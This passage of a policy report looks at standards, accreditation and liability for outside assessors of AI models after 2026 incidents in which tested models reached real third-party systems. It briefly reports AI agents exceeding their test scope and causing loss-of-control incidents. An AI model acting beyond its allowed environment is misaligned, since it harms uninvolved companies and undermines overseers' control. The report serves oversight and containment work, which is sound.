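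Neither text is likely to pass unchanged. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will rewrite the part that overrides state laws. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) cites sources who said in September that only a separate Senate bill, by Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune, had a chance of passing before 2027.

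### Voluntary standards

The closest thing to a general standard for assessors is AEF-1, released in late 2025 by the AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition of independent evaluation organisations. It sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency in third-party evaluations. It predates the summer incidents, and containment isn't one of its main subjects.

The Frontier Model Forum, which developers fund, advises on what to test. In June, its director told Congress that cyber tests should be harder, reflect realistic threats and combine several methods (Meserole, 2026, *The AI Security Landscape*). He also recommended firm technical controls around an AI agent's environment, which would be useful in a cyber range. His testimony contains no rules on which assessors may call themselves independent or publish results, and he deliberately avoided advocating specific policies.

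The documents written after the incidents deal mostly with containment, as one would expect.

| Source | Independence | Access | Containment | Publication | Who checks compliance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Evaluator Forum, AEF-1 | Yes | Yes | Not a main subject | Yes | Apparently nobody |
| Frontier Model Forum, June testimony | No | No | General advice on securing agents | No | Nobody |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute, advice on sharing information | No | No | No | Yes | Nobody |
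| Anthropic, rules for outside testers after the incidents | No | No | Yes | No | Anthropic, as the customer |
| AISI, new controls for its own tests | No | No | Yes | No | AISI, with support from the National Cyber Security Centre |
| Irregular, promised white paper | Unknown | Unknown | Yes, by its own description | Unknown | Unknown |

An assessor could follow everything in the table without a visit from an independent inspector. Anthropic's rules are the most likely to change behaviour, because a firm that breaks them may lose a client. But Anthropic also missed the open connection for months, so its checks deserve only moderate trust. For now, a buyer's best option is to write the relevant conditions into the contract and ask for proof of each one.

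### What human testers and laboratories have to show

Human penetration testers, who break into companies' networks with permission, can join CREST, a non-profit body for the security industry. CREST reviews a firm's procedures, testing methods, staff checks and handling of client data before accepting it, and examines individual testers separately. Members sign a code of conduct, and clients can complain to CREST about a member's work.

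Much of this would suit AI assessors, because Irregular and its rivals also handle dangerous tools and confidential material and need a written scope before they start. But CREST's usual exams measure whether a person can hack, while in an AI test the model does the hacking. A skilled human attacker may know little about choosing a harness or interpreting hundreds of runs. An exam for people who set up or review AI tests could measure whether they can find a false prompt, a broken grader or an open connection in a practice range.

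ISO/IEC 17025 is a stricter model, an international standard for testing laboratories in fields from food safety to engineering. A national accreditation body, such as UKAS in Britain, sends specialists to watch tests and inspect the staff, equipment, methods and records. It repeats these visits to check that standards haven't slipped. Accreditation covers only the tests the specialists have examined, so a laboratory can't claim it for all its work.

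Three of the standard's requirements would help with problems in AI testing. The laboratory has to evaluate the uncertainty of its measurements, which would discourage reporting a score like "7 of 11" without any uncertainty. If it declares a pass or fail, it has to define the rule for deciding and, in most cases, agree on it with the customer beforehand. It also has to compare its results with other laboratories' where it can, often by testing the same sample.

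For AI assessors, that sample could be an open-weight model such as GLM-5.2 and a small range built by the accreditation body. Each firm would use its own harness, and the body would compare the scores and transcripts. The body could also deliberately leave open one connection to a harmless outside server and see which firms noticed before their first run, which would test containment much better than a written policy can.

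Irregular changes its test suites every few months, though, and accreditation inspectors might take longer than that to approve a new version. It would be better to accredit how a firm designs and checks its tests than to accredit each set of tasks. Accreditation has a conflict of interest too, because laboratories pay the body that accredits them, but it is milder because the body has many customers and other accreditation bodies review its work.

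Inspectors can also find incompetence more easily than bias. If an inspector had asked Irregular in spring 2026 to prove that its test machines were offline, the firm would probably have found the fault. The inspector would have had much more trouble noticing that a report described an ambiguous run too cautiously.

### Who is liable when a test harms a third party

Lawyers and officials have written little so far about laws and standards for outside assessors. In August, Martin reported that legal liability was unresolved. Irregular, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta didn't answer when he asked whether victims were considering legal action or whether the police had contacted the companies about possible computer misuse offences.

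Executive Order 14409 directs the attorney general to prioritise cases against anyone who uses AI to access computers illegally. It was signed seven weeks before the first disclosure and doesn't mention accidents during tests, so it leaves open whether a developer or an assessor would face charges for such an accident.

The law firm Lowenstein Sandler has written about the problem of getting evidence after an AI attack. In the incidents Anthropic disclosed in July, the companies that caused the harm held the main records, and at least some victims learned of the harm only when they were notified, months after the earliest activity. This could affect when a victim has to report a breach and whether it can prove its case. The firm advises companies to keep records that can distinguish an AI attacker from ordinary automated traffic. It also suggests contracts that require AI suppliers and their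 testing partners to report incidents that spread to the company's systems.

That advice helps only companies with a suitable contract. The business that shared its name with Irregular's fictional target probably had no reason to sign one with an AI tester. Such a company depends on the notification clause in the contract between the developer and the assessor. The developer and the assessor should also agree in that contract on who pays for the damage.

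Reporting laws may not help either. California counts loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury, which none of the known test incidents did. The FRONTIER Act has no such condition and would give developers 72 hours to report a loss of control to the Commerce Department. But it doesn't define "loss of control", so a developer might argue that a model following a faulty prompt was still under control.
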